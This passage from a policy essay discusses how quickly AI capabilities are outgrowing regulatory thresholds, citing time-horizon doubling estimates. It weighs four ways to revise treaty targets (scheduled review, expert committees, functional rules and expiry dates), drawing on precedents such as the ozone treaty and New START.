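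The seven-month figure is the firmer of the two because it covers the whole period from 2019 to 2025. The evidence for faster growth since 2024 is good but covers a shorter time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a doubling time of 89 days for that period. A correction in March lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, which would lengthen the doubling time only slightly. The UK AI Security Institute estimated 4.2 months in May 2026, using the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time, and Anthropic gave roughly four months in June. These estimates draw partly on the same models and measurements, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

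It is unclear whether the faster rate has continued, because METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The table's five-year figures are useful mainly as a warning against extending either trend that far.

A task 512 times as long is not 512 times as dangerous, either. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by a fairly steady 14 points a year since September 2024, which would add 42 points over three years. The gap looks more dramatic on one scale than on the other, but on both, a standard would appear several generations after the models it was written for.

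### Four ways to revise a target

**Scheduled review** is the simplest method. WHO declared the international spread of polio an emergency in May 2014 and asked a committee to reassess it every three months. The committee held its 45th meeting in May 2026, according to GPEI's *Public Health Emergency Status*, so it has nearly kept to its schedule for twelve years. But a review can become a routine renewal, and it gives companies a known date on which to lobby for a weaker rule.

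How often states should review a target depends on how wrong it can become before it stops being useful. If a target is still acceptable after models' time horizons have doubled, states should review it every four to seven months, depending on the doubling rate. An annual meeting would be too late even at the slower rate.

**An expert committee with power to change numbers** can act between diplomatic meetings. The members of the ozone treaty can adjust its limits without ratification, though they do so by vote and not through a committee. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission change the compute threshold for general-purpose models unless the European Parliament or the member governments object, so the Commission can act much faster than a treaty conference.

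Members of such a committee may come to depend on the industry for information and future jobs. Governments may also refuse to be bound by people they did not elect, particularly if a change would hurt a national champion. One safeguard is to let the committee tighten a limit on its own, within bounds set in the treaty, but require a vote of the member states to loosen it. Companies would then have to argue for a weaker rule in public.

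**A rule tied to function** describes what must not happen and sets no numerical limit, so it does not go out of date when training becomes more efficient. It might require a developer to prevent its model from giving significant help with a biological weapon, however much computation went into training the model.

But with a functional rule, someone has to decide in each case what counts as significant. The second Basel accord moved toward this kind of rule when it asked banks to estimate their own risk, and their estimates turned out too low. Loosening is hardest to notice under a functional rule, because the wording can stay the same while regulators accept weaker and weaker evidence. The rule works better if public testers decide what passes and publish their tests where this would not help attackers.

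**An expiry date** forces states to decide whether to keep a target. States may accept a strict limit more readily if they know it will end, and a limit that everyone considers obsolete won't stay in force just because they can't agree on a new one. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995.

If an agreement has an expiry date, its opponents only have to wait for it to lapse. New START, which limited American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. An AI agreement could make waiting work against opponents by tightening the limit whenever members fail to agree. For instance, a compute threshold might fall by two-thirds each year unless members voted to keep it. That rate would roughly match the slowest published estimate of efficiency gains. Some states would see automatic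 tightening as a trap and refuse to join, so the agreement would also need a way to withdraw.

These methods work better together. For AI, the treaty could state the function, such as preventing a model from carrying out a serious cyber attack without human help. A committee could then set the test and the passing score and review both every six months. Each test should have an expiry date, but the function should not, because losing it by default would be dangerous. A test's approval could lapse once the leading models scored above 90% on it, unless the committee showed that it was still useful.
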